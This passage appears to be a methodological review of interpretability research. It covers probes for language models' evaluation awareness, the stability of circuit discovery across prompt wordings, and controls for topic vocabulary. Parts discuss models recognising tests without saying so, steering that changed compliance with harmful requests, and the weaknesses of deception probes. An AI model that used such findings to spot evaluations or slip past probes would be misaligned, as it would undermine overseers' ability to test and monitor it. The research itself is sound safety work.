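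The result for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct may be more secure. Its score of 0.816 becomes 0.316 on the scale used here, well above the 0.15 to 0.22 that content-free directions reached in the two small models. But Nguyen and colleagues compared the best of 80 layers with a random direction at one layer, which made their control too easy to beat. Noël also did not test a model of that size.

### Two claims about size and depth

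Noël also reanalysed two published studies. In the first, Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that probe scores rise with model size across 15 models. The best of many layers will score above zero by luck, and larger models have more layers to choose from. When Noël subtracted an estimate of this advantage, the correlation between score and size fell only from +0.600 to +0.561, so the claim still holds.

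It has held up under only that one correction, though. Noël could not run the content-free control on those models, and the correction doesn't address the choice of wrapper. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its small models scored unusually high, possibly because they had seen the test data in training. If that exposure were the cause, the small Qwen models should outscore the large ones with any wrapper, but in Noël's experiment they did so with 18 of the 36 wrappers.

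The other claim comes from Manek (2026), who studied 11 models in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* and reported that, in both the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the best layer for detecting evaluation awareness is late in smaller models and early in larger ones. When Noël resampled the scoring prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median model and up to 83% in one. The top layers have nearly equal scores, so if two distant layers score 0.741 and 0.739, replacing a few prompts can reverse their order. The depth of the representation may change with model size, but the position of the highest score is too unstable to show it.

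Other studies also put the peak at very different layers. Nguyen and colleagues found their best probes around layer 24 of 80. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), trained probes on passages of models' written reasoning and steered at layers 62 and 63, close to the output. On the crossed prompts, Nayan and colleagues found that the best layer of Gemma-3-12B was layer 2 in the base model and layer 47 in the instruction-tuned version. Some of these differences may be real, but each study also used different prompts or a different kind of probe.

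### Evidence for more than format

Larger models may rely less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with up to about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and give their reasons, which another model then sorted. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial details such as made-up names. In models of around 12 billion, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt.

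Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so they also measured how much each input token contributed to the answer in two Phi-3 models. The top 5% of tokens supplied about 70% of the total contribution in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. This is consistent with the larger model relying less on a few conspicuous format cues, but it could still be responding to many small ones without understanding the context.

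They also tried to change the models' answers. Removing test-like wording from the prompts changed an average of 54% of answers in the three smaller models and 43% in the three larger ones. Steering away from evaluation changed 19% in the smaller models and 35% in the larger ones. The larger models therefore seem to depend somewhat less on wording, although most of the reasons they gave were still about format.

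To control for wording, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. The prompts in each pair differ only in phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the resulting direction separated honesty-benchmark questions from real user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer.

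The matched pairs make it unlikely that the direction simply represents multiple-choice layout. But Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts used for scoring still differed in topic, style and length, and a direction can separate such prompts for reasons unrelated to how the researcher built it. In Nemotron-49B, the direction changed sign between maths problems and questions about honesty, which a stable representation of evaluation should not do. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens, a threshold set on two other benchmarks classified the honesty questions worse than chance.

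Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no awareness of a test. Steering the activations towards evaluation raised the average awareness score, on a scale from 0 to 3, by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Steering equally hard in the opposite direction had less effect, so a general disturbance of the activations is unlikely to explain the increase. In Qwen3-32B, the results were irregular and some settings produced empty responses.

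Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once, which lowered its AUROC for recognising test transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552. A random vector changed it by 0.009. Steering towards evaluation also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and steering towards deployment made it less likely to. This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they think they are being tested.

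### A direction that steers but does not detect

Steering shows what happens when a researcher moves a model along a direction, but not whether the model's normal position along that direction reflects whether it believes it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues found that the correlation between a prompt's probe score and how much the model's response mentioned testing stayed below 0.19 at every layer, about the same as for random directions. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so a better check would require knowing what the model believed about each prompt.

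In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. The system prompt strongly affected how often the marker appeared. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the marker appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and 94.3% when the system prompt announced an evaluation. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the rate fell from 99.7% to 0.1% when the system prompt ruled out an evaluation, although the questions stayed the same.

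The researchers then tried to predict the marker from activations before the model produced it. They used ten probes built on the original model, including the 16-pair direction that Heidari and colleagues used. The table gives the probes' results just before the model began reasoning and the effect of steering along the 16-pair direction.

| Prompts | AUROC, 16-pair direction | AUROC, best probe overall | Marker rate, unsteered | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
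|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user messages) | 0.477 | 0.794 | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |

On three of the four sets, the 16-pair direction strongly changed how often the marker appeared but could not predict it. The direction did predict the marker on the fourth set, BBH, but this is probably another wording effect. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that difference alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973.

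The 16-pair direction may resemble the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described, which can change the output but hardly vary between normal prompts. Or it may vary for reasons unrelated to the model's belief, which would hide the signal.

The best probe was the average direction for passages in which the original model had mentioned a test. It did fairly well on real user messages but was close to chance on EvalAwareBench and Triggers. Two other interpretability methods were also unreliable. Part of the failure may come from building the probes on the original model and applying them after fine-tuning. The marker is also an imperfect label, because it tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions but not on those where it had been suspicious of the user's intentions.

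Donnelly and colleagues compared prompts within each dataset, whereas most earlier studies compared benchmark questions with user messages. A probe can do well on the earlier comparison by recognising where a prompt came from. It mostly can't do this within a dataset, and there the matched-pair direction's performance fell to chance.

Format may still be part of genuine evaluation awareness. People recognise an exam partly by its layout, and a model that suspects a test when it sees four lettered options is often right. The MMLU result shows that a model, at least after special training, can also use information about its situation to override the format. The steering results make it plausible that ordinary models represent the difference between tests and deployment, as Nguyen and colleagues claimed. But their probe scores are weak evidence that a particular prompt made the model suspect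 a test, and the best-layer results so far do not reliably locate that suspicion in the network.

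## Whether different wordings use different circuits

When researchers reword their prompts, they often find a different circuit. Sampling explains some of this, since Méloux and colleagues found different circuits just by resampling from the same set of prompts. Studies from 2026 support two possible explanations for the rest. The model may process each wording through a different mechanism, in which case a circuit explains only prompts similar to those used to find it. Or the model may have a single mechanism with interchangeable parts, and each search may select different ones.

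### How a search scores connections

An automated search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one node to another if the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream. For each pair of clean and corrupted prompts, the search estimates how much the output would change if only that edge carried its corrupted value. It averages each edge's scores over all pairs and keeps the highest-scoring edges, usually just enough to reproduce about 80% of the model's behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that averaging assumes the model processes every prompt in the same way. The search returns a single circuit even if the model processes some prompts differently.

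Testing every edge separately is slow, so many methods estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) that the usual estimate can rank edges wrongly. Suppose the prompt changes from corrupted to clean in three steps. An activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the output's sensitivity to it is 1, 0 and 1. Its true contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. The usual method multiplies the total rise, 5/3, by the average sensitivity, 2/3, and gets 10/9, so it would rank this edge above one whose true contribution is 1.

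Wu and colleagues instead multiply the rise by the sensitivity at each step. When they drew new prompts from the same source, their circuits were at least as stable as those from the usual method. Scoring errors are therefore less likely to explain the differences they found between wordings.

### Circuits from different templates

Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from 15 templates, such as "The book from the tables", each with a singular and a plural version. The circuits fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Each group covers several templates, so the model does not have a separate circuit for every template.

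In one case, running a prompt with another prompt's circuit made the wrong verb forms more probable than the right ones. After "The teachers the parent" (the start of a phrase like "The teachers the parent knows"), the full model gave the right forms 0.120 more probability than the wrong ones. When Wu and colleagues ran this prompt with the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and", the difference fell to −0.224. The two prompts' circuits overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.126.

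People can phrase a task in countless ways, so Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a whole task. They also tested models trained with most weights forced to zero, to see whether simpler models use one circuit for all templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, the average overlap between circuits for different templates rose from 0.306 to 0.342 as the number of non-zero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose to a comparable level, so each component may simply serve more functions.

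The agreement templates, however, differ in more than phrasing. In six of the 15, the noun that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts is the last word, as in "The teachers the parent", so its number is already available at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine, the noun comes earlier, as in "The book from the tables", and attention heads have to move that information to the final position. The two kinds of prompt would need different edges even if the model applied the same agreement rule to both, which could explain the two groups. The two prompts in the failed transfer also differ in this way.

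### Testing a circuit on another variant

Rai and colleagues went beyond counting shared edges and tested whether a circuit from one variant of a task works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: indirect object identification, remembering which object is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model could not do.

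For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing the top 5% of edges, then measured its faithfulness on 200 prompts from another variant. Faithfulness is scaled like the normalised effect of a patch, where 1 matches the full model's result and 0 matches that of a fully corrupted run. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit's faithfulness was lower than that of the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

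| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer works both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that failed both ways are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms. A one-way failure is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other. In *Induction Meets Biology*, for example, the circuit for inexact repeats in proteins worked fully on exact repeats, but the circuits for exact repeats did not fully work on inexact ones. The model seems to use the same core mechanism for both, plus additional components when the copies differ.

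Most of these comparisons also involve more than wording. Nearly three-quarters of the pairs come from the task with boxes, where most variants change the number of boxes or which box the question is about. With eight boxes, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, which had the same phrasing but a relevant object in a different place. The addition task included variants that differed only in phrasing, such as "the sum of" and "the addition of", and no addition pair failed in both directions.

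Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before averaging. They tested this on mixtures of the seven pairs that had failed both ways. Depending on the pair, 87% to 100% of the prompts were in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. In four of the seven mixtures, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants. However, the researchers also saw a boundary between variants in two of the seven when they split the prompts at random as a control. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

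### The same task with rarer words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the template fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the same five words again, after which the model should repeat the target. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the repeated five, so nothing in the prompt indicates which word comes next.

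The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, based on how often each word occurs in the models' training data. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same distribution of word lengths. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. They used three independent samples per condition and five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. They found the circuits with ACDC, a search method that removes an edge if corrupting it changes the model's output by less than a set threshold.

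| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. But the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. In the models larger than 70M parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

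The circuits do not all contain this shared core, though. The edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the models have several routes for the same computation. ACDC removes edges one at a time, so a small difference between prompts can determine which of two equivalent routes it keeps. In line with this, 87% to 93% of the edges found in only one condition appeared in just one of that condition's three samples.

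The researchers also report that adding a band's specific edges to the edges common to all conditions helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helped the band itself. However, the gain on the band itself equals the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit, so the added edges probably include many that several bands share. Those shared edges should help other bands too.

### How small a difference the study could detect

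Circuits were 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on the others, and the advantage was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculate that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. A large advantage is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

They attribute the remaining advantage to resample ablation, because the advantage disappeared when they set the removed edges to zero. But zeroing the edges reduced accuracy to near chance in the three largest models, which left little to compare. When they used average activations, the advantage in those models was larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, though it was not statistically significant. A small real advantage remains possible.

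They also patched the residual stream at the final token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In models of 160M parameters and above, the output followed the donor prompt in at least 94% of cases, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is limited evidence that the bands share a mechanism, because the results come from each model's best layer. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M that was the last layer, where patching the final token copies a finished answer however the model reached it. The best layers of the two larger models were also in the last quarter of the network.

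Frequency did affect the depth at which the model settled on its prediction. The researchers converted each layer's residual stream into a prediction, as if it were the last layer's, and checked at which layer this prediction settled on the final answer. With rare words, it settled later in all five models. In Pythia-1.4B the delay was about 29% of the model's depth, or seven of its 24 layers. A difference in word frequency between two prompt sets could therefore be mistaken for a finding about depth.

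### A control with two known routes

As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under the first, the model had to copy the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the second, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised in training. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could therefore have different answers.

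Seven models learned both rules. The researchers checked, without using circuit discovery, whether the rules relied on different components. In six of the seven models, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, while disabling the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

They ran the full circuit analysis on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. When tested on the other rule's prompts, circuits were right 57.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two rules' answers.

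The analysis can therefore detect two largely separate mechanisms, but the control doesn't show that the analysis would detect two mechanisms that share most of their components, or competing mechanisms in a model trained on ordinary text.

### Keeping edges or whole components

Most circuit studies use a more lenient test than this one. They keep all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of its edges is in the circuit. For example, if the search selected only one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, they would keep all 100.

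Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the edges common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose from about 12% with only the selected edges to about 97% with all outgoing edges. In Pythia-70M, it rose by 22 percentage points. The lenient test, which keeps all outgoing edges, inflates accuracy less for complete circuits because their accuracy is already high. But it can make a fragment look like a nearly complete circuit, and it hides differences between circuits that connect the same components differently.

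### Whether the findings conflict

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main analysis on subject-verb agreement, the task Wu and colleagues used. They kept the template fixed and varied the frequency of the nouns. In Pythia-160M, the circuit overlap was 0.69 between frequency bands and 0.71 between samples from the same band. Wu and colleagues found that circuits differed between templates in this model too. The two studies used different search methods, but together they suggest that changing the template affects the agreement circuit much more than changing how common the nouns are.

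These findings are compatible because a new template can change where the relevant word is and how its information reaches the final token, while a rarer noun in the same place leaves that route unchanged. It remains open whether two phrasings use different circuits when the relevant words are in the same positions. Rai and colleagues' addition variants come closest to testing this, but they cover only a few phrasings in one model.

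Part of the apparent disagreement also comes from how the studies define successful transfer. In a side experiment on Pythia-160M, Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten distractor words from the copying task:

| Prompts behind the circuit | Accuracy without distractors | Accuracy with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Without distractors | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| With distractors | 88.9% | 92.4% |

They divide each circuit's accuracy on the other kind of prompt by its accuracy on its own kind. The ratios are 80.4/82.7 for the circuit from the shorter prompts and 88.9/92.4 for the circuit from the longer ones, an average of about 97%, which they count as successful transfer. Rai and colleagues instead compare each circuit with the one found for the kind of prompt being tested. By that standard, the circuit from the shorter prompts is 12 points worse on the longer ones (80.4% against 92.4%), while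 the circuit from the longer prompts is 6 points better on the shorter ones (88.9% against 82.7%). The same results could therefore count as a failure to transfer from shorter prompts to longer ones, but not from longer to shorter.

The frequency bands show a similar asymmetry. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. In the agreement task, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

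### What transfer tests add to overlap

Overlap measures how many edges two circuits share but not whether the remaining edges matter. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits with an overlap of 0.366 worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, so overlap could not distinguish them. Pairs that failed both ways had a lower median of 0.45, but this was still higher than the overlap between many of the interchangeable frequency circuits.

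Successful transfer doesn't prove that two sets of prompts share a mechanism either, because a circuit can contain more than one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the boxes task, and the boxes circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Rai and colleagues then searched for a single circuit using an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits (0.92 and 0.60). About 15% of its edges came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the boxes circuit, and 28% from both. Someone who saw only the high scores might conclude that the model handles both tasks the same way.

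ACDC can also make transfer look easier than it is, because it keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together. If an edge matters at the third word in one set of prompts and at the tenth in another, a circuit found on either set will work on both.

### The choice of contrast

The difference between the clean and corrupted prompts also affects which circuit is found, because a search misses edges that behave the same way on both. *Induction Meets Biology* compared four corruptions and found the smallest circuits when it replaced one copy of the repeat with chemically similar amino acids. The circuits found with the other corruptions contained most of the same components.

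As a negative control for the corruption, the researchers altered a different segment at the same distance from the masked position. This worsened the model's predictions much less, so damage to the sequence alone does not explain the results.

The choice of contrast had somewhat more effect on which individual neurons the researchers found. When they switched the contrast from similar amino acids to shuffling, they found 83% of the neurons again, but only 73.5% of those that seemed to represent biological properties such as amino-acid similarity. A contrast based on chemical similarity may have favoured some of these neurons.

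The contrast matters even more when the researcher compares two separate sets of prompts. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, look for circuits behind behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Their edges connect features, which are directions that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations. An edge counts as active on a prompt if both features are active and point in similar directions. Its score is:

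score = share of target prompts with the edge active − share of contrast prompts with the edge active

They keep up to 30 edges that score above 0.05. Their sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions in which a fictional person first states an opinion. If a researcher compared these questions with ordinary chat messages, an edge that responds to lettered options could be active on every target prompt and no contrast prompt, giving it the maximum score of 1. An edge that responds to the stated opinion might be active on 60% of the target prompts and 20% of the contrast prompts, for a score of 0.4. If both sets used lettered options, the format edge would score 0, but the opinion edge could still score above 0.05.

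Saadatinia and colleagues report that redrawing the contrast examples did not change their steering vectors or how well they worked. Their results are therefore unlikely to be due to an unlucky sample, but redrawing cannot remove a difference in format between the two sources of prompts.

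## Ways to separate topic vocabulary from the property under study

To separate wording from the property, a researcher has to write new prompts, measure how much of the result wording alone could explain, or remove the effect of wording from the activations. The table lists methods roughly from strongest to weakest, starting with those that control wording when the researcher writes the prompts and ending with those that try to correct for it afterwards.

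| Method | What it removes | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | Most differences in topic, length and style | The changed words themselves |
| Crossed design | The link between the property and the wording that the researcher varied | Wording differences that the researcher did not vary |
| Wording-only contrast | Nothing, but it measures the effect of wording by itself | Wording that matters only when the property is present |
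| Same wording without the property | The possibility that those words alone produce the effect | Differences in framing |
| Test on unseen vocabulary | Any benefit from memorising particular words | Reliance on words with similar meanings |
| Word-count baseline | Nothing, but it shows how far words alone could explain a score | Uncertainty about what the probe uses |
| Removal of a lexical direction | The linear trace of the wording | Non-linear traces |

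### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two prompts that differ as little as possible. "How do I poison a dog?" and "How do I wash a dog?" have the same length and sentence structure, so length and structure can't explain a difference in the model's activations. But "poison" is an alarming word as well as the word that makes the request harmful, so a layer that responds to the word would give the same result as a layer that responds to harm.

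A slightly larger edit works better here. "How do I stop a dog from eating rat poison?" and "How do I get a dog to eat rat poison?" both mention a dog and poison, but only the second is harmful. The verbs still differ, so the researcher should also include harmless requests that use "get", such as "How do I get a dog to stop eating rat poison?" Otherwise "get" could become the confound instead of "poison".

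Writing such pairs takes work. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) gives this effort as the main practical reason researchers rarely search for circuits outside a few standard tasks.

### Crossing harm with alarming words

A crossed design combines every level of the property with every level of the wording, so two levels of each require four kinds of prompt. The scores here are invented and could be the average output of a probe at one layer.

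| Request | Alarming words | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Yes | "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" | 10 |
| Harmful | No | "What can I feed my neighbour's dog so that it never wakes up?" | 7 |
| Harmless | Yes | "How do I keep rat poison away from my dog?" | 5 |
| Harmless | No | "What can I feed my dog so that it sleeps well?" | 1 |

A researcher who compares only harmful requests full of alarming words with harmless requests that have none will find an effect of 10 − 1 = 9. All four scores together give a more detailed answer:

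- Harm adds 10 − 5 = 5 when the words are alarming and 7 − 1 = 6 when they are not, an average of 5.5.
- Alarming words add 10 − 7 = 3 to harmful requests and 5 − 1 = 4 to harmless ones, an average of 3.5.
- The interaction is the difference between these differences: 5 − 6 = −1, or equally 3 − 4 = −1.

The two averages add up to the usual 9, so vocabulary accounts for 39% of what the researcher would have attributed to harm. The interaction here means that alarming words make less difference to a request that is already harmful. It cancels out of the usual contrast, so more data of the same two kinds would not reveal it. It could be a fact about the model or a result of the scale, for example if scores cannot go above 10.

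Repeating the calculation at every layer gives one curve for harm and another for vocabulary. In the earlier four-layer example, this would have recovered the two columns that the researcher could not see. In a patching experiment, the researcher copies activations between prompts that differ in one factor, such as a harmful and a harmless request that both contain alarming words.

The design separates only the factors that the researcher crosses. Both harmful examples in the table mention a neighbour, and both examples without alarming words are longer than the others. The 5.5 could therefore include an effect of "neighbour", and the 3.5 an effect of length. Using many sets of four prompts helps only if these incidental differences vary from set to set.

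*AfriSyCo* (2026), which tests whether models abandon correct answers to questions in African languages, independently varies two features of a follow-up message. The message presents a wrong answer as either correct or a candidate, and it may or may not ask the model to check. All four versions name the same wrong answer, so mentioning it cannot explain a difference between them. The experiment repeats this design with three families of phrasing, in case the result depends on one choice of words.

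### What 96 prompts and 24 word pairs separated

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) used a larger crossed design to study how alarming words affect a model's decision to refuse a request. They took 24 pairs of words of matched length, each with one alarming and one neutral word, such as "bomb" and "garden", and appended each word to each of 96 prompts. They then subtracted the activation for the neutral word from the activation for the alarming one. This removes whatever the two versions share, including the request and the presence of an extra word.

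The result is a grid of 2,304 differences, which they split into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

μ is the average over all prompts and word pairs. A(p) is the average for prompt p minus μ, and B(w) is the average for word pair w minus μ. I(p, w) is the remainder, which is specific to that combination of prompt and word pair. The table gives each part's share of the total squared size of the differences in Qwen3.5-4B, at a late layer and at the last two tokens before the model's answer.

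| Part | Second-to-last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all prompts and words | 30% | 21% |
| Prompt | 32% | 33% |
| Word | 15% | 16% |
| Interaction | 23% | 30% |

The prompt's share is large even though the subtraction has removed the prompt itself, because alarming words affect some requests more strongly than others, or in a different way. With a single prompt, a researcher could not have separated this prompt-specific effect from the effect common to all the prompts.

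Zhang and colleagues checked whether the common part generalised by dividing the prompts and the word pairs into four groups each. They tested every cell of the grid against an average that included neither its prompt nor its word. In 95% of held-out cells, the difference pointed in the common direction. Cells that moved further in that direction also tended to have larger changes in refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 after adjusting for each prompt's and each word's average.

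How much of the difference was specific to the appended word depended on the token measured. At the word itself, 70–88% of the difference was specific to the word, and it barely predicted refusal. Just before the answer, the common part was larger than the word-specific part from layer 12 onwards. A researcher who recorded activations only at the word would have measured mostly which word was appended.

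Each comparison changed the vocabulary but not what was requested, like the comparison between 5 and 1 in the invented example. The grid separates the general effect of alarming words from the effects of particular words and prompts. It would also need matched harmful and harmless requests to separate vocabulary from harm.

### Keeping the words and dropping the property

Other controls keep the topic vocabulary but remove the property under study, such as the harmless requests that mention poison. If those requests score as high as harmful ones, the score does not measure harm.

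Shuffling a prompt's words is a simple way to separate topic vocabulary from the property under study. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token trigger, and uses the same nine tokens in random order as a control. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a shuffled version of a supportive message as a control for a model that is stuck on a broken tool. But shuffled text is unusual, and a model may respond to the disorder.

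A fluent control avoids this problem. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), one prompt presents some text as the answer, and the control presents exactly the same words as unrelated text. According to the paper, the two prompts still differ in framing.

### Deception probes on honest text

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One probe was trained on data in which the model was told to complete facts honestly or deceptively, and the other on data in which it played characters with a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues gave both probes text that resembled deception but was honest in context, so any detection was a false positive.

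| Honest text | Instruction probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| A game of "wrong answers only" | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| An actor reciting a false excuse | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 4% | 96% |
| An alien visitor's answers | Below 36% | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase of a deceptive line | Below 36% | Below 36% |
| Translation of a deceptive line | Below 36% | Below 36% |

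They conclude that the probes do not detect the intent to deceive, and may instead respond to role-play, false statements or the subject of deception. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the results well, because the paraphrases and translations also conveyed deceptive lines but seldom triggered the probes. Averaging may explain part of that difference, since each score was the mean over a whole response and the published paraphrase begins and ends with ordinary remarks to the user. The alien's low rate may have another cause, which is that at least some of its answers were true. In the published example, it correctly names Russia as the largest country.

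Sarcastic answers are false, and the model presumably contains the information needed to identify them as false. A probe for deliberate falsehood would react to them, even though nobody is being deceived. To find out whether the probe detects falsehood or deception, one could vary the two independently, for instance by having an actor recite both true and false lines.

### Words in place of injected activations

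In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can report a change to their own activations. They listed ten words in a prompt and added a concept vector to the activation at one of them. The model then had to name the changed position or answer "none". Three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions.

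To test whether the models were just noticing a concept that didn't belong among the ten words, the researchers replaced one word with the concept word or a random word and injected nothing. The models named the replaced position in only 0.87% to 11.13% of trials, depending on the model and the labels.

Guessing probably explains much of the highest figure, which comes from Llama-3.1-8B with shuffled digits as labels. In that setting, the model named a position in 87% of trials even when nothing had changed. Random guesses at that rate would be right in about 9% of trials.

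The control shows that an out-of-place word does not produce the same report as an injected concept. It does not show that the models failed to detect the word, because the instructions were about injections and "none" was the correct answer. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well the models detect odd words when asked to. Asking the models which word does not belong would be a positive control.

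### The same words in ordinary descriptions

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) asked Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen 2.5-32B for 1,000 numbered observations of their own processing. Some words were more common in runs with particular activation patterns. For example, Llama used words like "loop" more often in runs where the size of the activation changed less from one token to the next.

These patterns might occur with these words in any text. As a descriptive control, Dadfar had the models write about subjects where the same words come up naturally, such as roller coasters for "loop" and lakes for "mirror". The table compares the correlations.

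| Model and words | Activation measure | Self-examination, 50 runs | Description, 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, "loop" | Similarity in size between neighbouring tokens | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Llama, "surge" | Largest size | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, "mirror" | Strength of slow fluctuations | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, "expand" | Strength of slow fluctuations | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| Qwen, "resonance" | Largest size | 0.54 | 0.16 |

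Dadfar counts five correspondences that vanished and one, for "surge", that persisted. The fifth to vanish, between "shimmer" and the variability of Llama's activations, had appeared only under steering. The control was worth running because the correlation for "surge" had looked just as specific to self-examination as the one for "loop".

For some words, the evidence that the correlation disappears in the control is weaker than it looks. With 25 runs, a correlation had to be at least 0.53 for the control to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the original correlation for "loop" was only 0.44. The relevant comparison is between the original and control correlations. A standard test of their difference gives p ≈ 0.002 for "mirror" and "expand", but about 0.10 for "loop" and 0.09 for "resonance".

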